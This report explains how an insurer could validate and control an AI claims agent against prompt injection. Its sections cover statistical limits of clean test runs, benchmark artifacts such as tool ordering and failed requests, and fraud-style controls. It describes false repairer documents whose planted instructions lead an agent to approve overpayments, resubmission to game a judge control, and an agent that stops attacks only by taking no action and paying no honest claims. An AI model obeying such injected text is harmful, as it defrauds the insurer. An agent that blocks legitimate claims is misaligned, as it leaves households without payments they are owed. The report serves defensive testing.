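| Independent tests with no success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Overpayments if 100 people try each month |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | Up to 5, or $18,000 |
| 300 | 1% | Up to 1, or $3,600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Up to 0.1, or $360 |

The last column gives the average monthly loss if attacks succeed at the upper-bound rate and each success costs $3,600. One successful attack in 60 tests would raise the bound from 5% to about 7.7%.

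Running the agent 3,000 times may not produce 3,000 independent tests. If the validators put 100 different attacks into 30 files each, the 30 results for each attack will tend to agree. A standard correction for grouped samples divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ is the correlation within a group. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 tests count as only about 194 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 1.5%. When every test is clean, the validators can't estimate ρ from the results and have to assume a value.

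The bound also depends on what counts as one test. If a household can submit 15 versions of a letter, one test must be a series of up to 15 attempts. After 60 such series fail, a total of 900 attempts, the chance that the next series succeeds could still be as high as 5%.

A bigger problem is that the bound covers only attacks like those tried. It relies on random sampling, but nobody can randomly sample the attacks people will invent, and attackers will pick whichever works best. The new attacks that CAISI wrote usually beat a model that had resisted most of the old ones. Even 3,000 clean tests with the old attacks would not have shown whether the model could resist the new ones. The count also restarts with each model update, because the earlier results describe a different model.

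Security tests are therefore better at finding weaknesses than at showing that none remain. A report that skilled attackers failed to break the agent in 200 hours, even though they saw all its replies, would be more useful to an insurer than a long list of old attacks that the agent resisted.

### When a benchmark's verdict misleads

The reported success rate can be wrong even for attacks that testers tried. Bounite and Iklassov examined this in November 2026 using Agent Security Bench, a public set of test attacks in which planted instructions are meant to make an agent call the attacker's tool. They found that several things could change the score even when the agent and the attack stayed the same.

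The order in which a test lists an agent's tools can change the result, so a supplier could truthfully report different attack success rates for the same agent. In tests of the small open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B, attacks succeeded in 193 of 400 cases (48%) when the test software sorted the tools alphabetically, and in 118 (30%) when it reversed the order. The attackers' tools all had names starting with capital letters, which computers sort before lower-case ones, so alphabetical sorting put those tools first.

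Such accidents can also make a defence look better than it is. One defence repeats the user's task after each tool result. It reduced successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B by 4.5 percentage points in one comparison and by 1.8 in another that differed only in a technical setting. Bounite and Iklassov propose a strict test. Let Δ be the measured effect of the defence, and let mₐ and m_b be the shares of cases whose outcome changes with the setting alone, without and with the defence. They credit the defence only if both measured effects satisfy:

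|Δ| > mₐ + m_b

Here the setting changed 59 of the 400 outcomes without the defence and 44 with it, so the margin was (59 + 44) ÷ 400 = 25.8 points. The defence failed this test, but running both versions with the same eight random tool orders showed a reduction of 4.8 points that was unlikely to be due to chance. An insurer that expects a small effect should use this second method, because the strict test can miss real improvements.

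A broken test can make a system look perfectly secure. In four runs, the model server rejected all 400 requests because of a formatting problem, and the benchmark reported a 0% attack success rate. A partial failure is harder to notice. For the model Mistral-Nemo-12B, the reported attack success rate was 30.0% with a defence that put markers around the task and 30.5% without it, but many requests had never reached the model. Among the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, the defence raised the attack success rate from 30.3% to 35.6%.

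The benchmark also counts an attack as stopped when the agent does nothing. A written warning stopped 110 attacks on Mistral-Nemo-12B, but in 76 of them the agent made no tool call. With the same warning, Llama-3.1-8B completed 17.0% of its ordinary tasks, down from 50.5%. A claims agent that never paid anyone would pass every test for wrongful approvals, so attack results are of little use to an insurer unless it also knows how many honest claims the agent paid correctly in the same test.

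Most of these figures come from fairly small models, but newer ones have a related problem. Identical reruns changed the outcome in 13.8% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. An insurer reading a supplier's security score should therefore ask for repeated runs, the number of failed requests and the share of cases in which the agent acted. The benchmark may also have bugs. CAISI's staff had to fix several in *AgentDojo*'s attack scenarios during their own tests.

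Bounite and Iklassov also tested a control that an insurer could use in live decisions. The software shows a judge model the same evidence in three shuffled orders and accepts a decision only if all three answers agree. This cut contradictory decisions from 3–47% of proposals to 0–2%, depending on the judge, but left 5–65% of proposals without an agreed decision, and these would have to go to a person. The insurer has to keep the three orders secret and reuse them when someone resubmits the same evidence. Otherwise a claimant could keep resubmitting it until a favourable order came up. An agreed decision can still be wrong, since a false addendum can fool the model in any order.

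### Controls borrowed from staff fraud

Insurers have long guarded against employees who steal or make careless payments. They limit how much each adjuster can approve and require a second signature for larger sums. They also separate duties, so that the person who approves a claim can't change the bank account that receives the money. This separation applies to an agent with almost no change.

An authority limit can also apply to an agent, but it allows far more damage because the agent decides more claims. An adjuster who can approve up to $5,000 per claim and decides ten claims a day can misdirect at most $50,000 a day. An agent with the same limit that decides 10,000 claims a month can misdirect about $1.7 million a day. The agent therefore needs a limit on its total payments as well as on each claim.

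Dual approval works because two people seldom make the same mistake or agree to the same fraud. If each misses a false claim 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both miss it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Two copies of one model reading the same file are hardly independent, so both could miss it close to 20% of the time. Using a different model as the second approver would help, since attacks that succeed on one model often fail on another, though many work on both. A person who checks the insurer's own records would be a better second approver.

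Staff controls also rely on deterrence. Adjusters know they can lose their jobs or go to prison for approving false claims. The threat of dismissal does not deter an agent, and a repairer who deceives it may be hard to identify. Insurers can still deter repairers by investigating suspicious documents and referring fraud to the authorities.

### Published frameworks and certificates

Several organisations publish lists of risks and controls that an insurer could use to decide what to test. FINOS warns that attackers may get an agent to approve transactions it should have sent for manual review. It lists weak points such as unchecked values in tool calls and overly broad permissions. OWASP, a software security non-profit, has a top-ten list of risks for AI agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Apps Flags Five Attack Classes* (Cross, 2026) covers dangers such as prompt injection and agents that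 gain excessive privileges.

NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury lists testing and assurance among its themes and thinks it could influence how companies check their suppliers. So far, much of NIST's work on securing agents is unfinished:

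- NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt a general catalogue of security controls to AI. ("Super intelligence" is the term US agencies have had to use for AI since September 2026.) It plans a version for single agents but by late October had published only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI.
- *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026) is a draft that classifies attacks and defences and defines terms for them. NIST (2026) describes its focus as attacks on agents and is accepting comments until December 18.
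- Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, continues a NIST series on how to identify agents and control what they may do. An insurer needs such controls to tell an agent's request from a manager's approval.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, covers what to do when an agent goes wrong. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents. Its ten voluntary practices include keeping evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and checking containment before a restart, all of which would suit an insurer. But it defines an incident as significant action that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. An approval caused by prompt injection therefore seems to fall outside the definition, because the attacker directed it through a document.

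Independent certificates and audit reports go further than these documents, since someone outside the company checks its work. They check quite different things:

| Certificate or report | What the outsider checks | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the organisation has a proper system for managing AI | Whether this agent resists a false document |
| SOC 2, Type 2 | Whether a supplier's controls, such as those on access to data, worked over a period | Whether the agent decides claims correctly |
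| AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents | The company's controls and the results of technical tests on the agent | How it handles attacks outside those tests |

AIUC-1 comes closest to what an insurer needs. But a supplier's certificate can't cover the prompt, tools and claim files that the insurer adds later, so the insurer still has to test the finished system.

### Evidence for paying without review

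Suppose the invented insurer wants its agent to pay water-damage claims without review when total payments on a claim are $1,500 or less. The agent would pay the household the correct $1,200, but a person would review the wrongful $4,800 first. People who learned the limit would ask for $1,500 or less, so the insurer has to show that it can tolerate losses of that size.

An insurer validating a claims agent should first state which attackers its tests assume, because otherwise nobody can judge whether the tests were hard enough. It might assume a household or repairer who knows the agent's limit, sees every refusal letter and can submit three versions of any document. It might exclude anyone with access to its own database, whom other controls must stop.

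The insurer should then test the controls written in ordinary code. Testers would make the agent request $1,501, two payments of $800 on the same claim, and a payment to an unknown account. The software should refuse every time, whatever the documents contain. Separate attack tests would show how easily the model accepts a false cause, but the case for a small limit shouldn't depend on the attacks' success rate, because a new attack could make that rate obsolete at any time.

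A more dependable argument comes from how quickly the insurer would discover a successful attack. Let K be the most it can lose on a claim and s the chance that it discovers a given manipulated payment. If discoveries are independent, the insurer can be 95% sure of finding at least one after about 3 ÷ s payments, by the same reasoning as in the clean tests. Its loss by then is at most about:

3 × K ÷ s

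If staff thoroughly re-examine a random 5% of these payments and catch 60% of the manipulated ones, then s = 0.05 × 0.6 = 3%. The insurer could make about 100 wrongful payments and lose $150,000 before finding one. If it re-examined 20%, those figures would fall to about 25 payments and $37,500.

Suppose 6,000 claims a month qualify, and a review costs $10 (15 minutes at $40 an hour). Paying them all without review saves $60,000 a month. Re-examining 5% of them would take $3,000 from that saving, and re-examining 20% would take $12,000. The larger sample costs an extra $108,000 a year and avoids up to $112,500 in losses per attack, so it looks worthwhile if the insurer expects such attacks more than about once a year. A thorough investigation would cost more than $10, which favours a smaller sample.

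The calculation assumes that reviewers finish before many more payments go out. A repairer who sent 200 false invoices in one day could collect the money before reviewers finished, so the agent also needs daily limits on its total payments and on payments linked to any one repairer.

Good logs help the insurer find the other victims of an attack it has discovered. For each payment, the log should link every fact to a document, page and author, and keep the extracted text, the tool calls and the versions of the model and prompt. The agent must not be able to edit the log. The entry for the $1,200 would show that the deductible came from the policy record but that the price and the cause came from the repairer. If that repairer turned out to be dishonest, staff could search for every other payment that relied on the repairer's statements.

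The insurer also needs a way to stop or recover wrong payments. Households may soon spend the money, so the simplest protection is to hold each payment for a day before sending it, which gives reviewers some time and hardly delays the repair. When an insurer pays a home claim in instalments, it may also be able to subtract an overpayment from the next one. Staff also have to correct the claim's status.

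None of this justifies letting the agent refuse claims without review, because the payment limit caps the insurer's losses but not the household's.

Finally, the insurer should decide in advance what would make it withdraw the agent's authority. Reasonable triggers include one confirmed approval caused by injected instructions, an untested model update, missing logs, or a fall in the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. Managers who set these rules only after something goes wrong will be tempted to explain the problem away. Withdrawal also means that people have to decide those 6,000 claims a month again, which takes 1,500 hours at 15 minutes each, so an insurer that has dismissed the adjusters who used to do this work can't easily switch the agent off.
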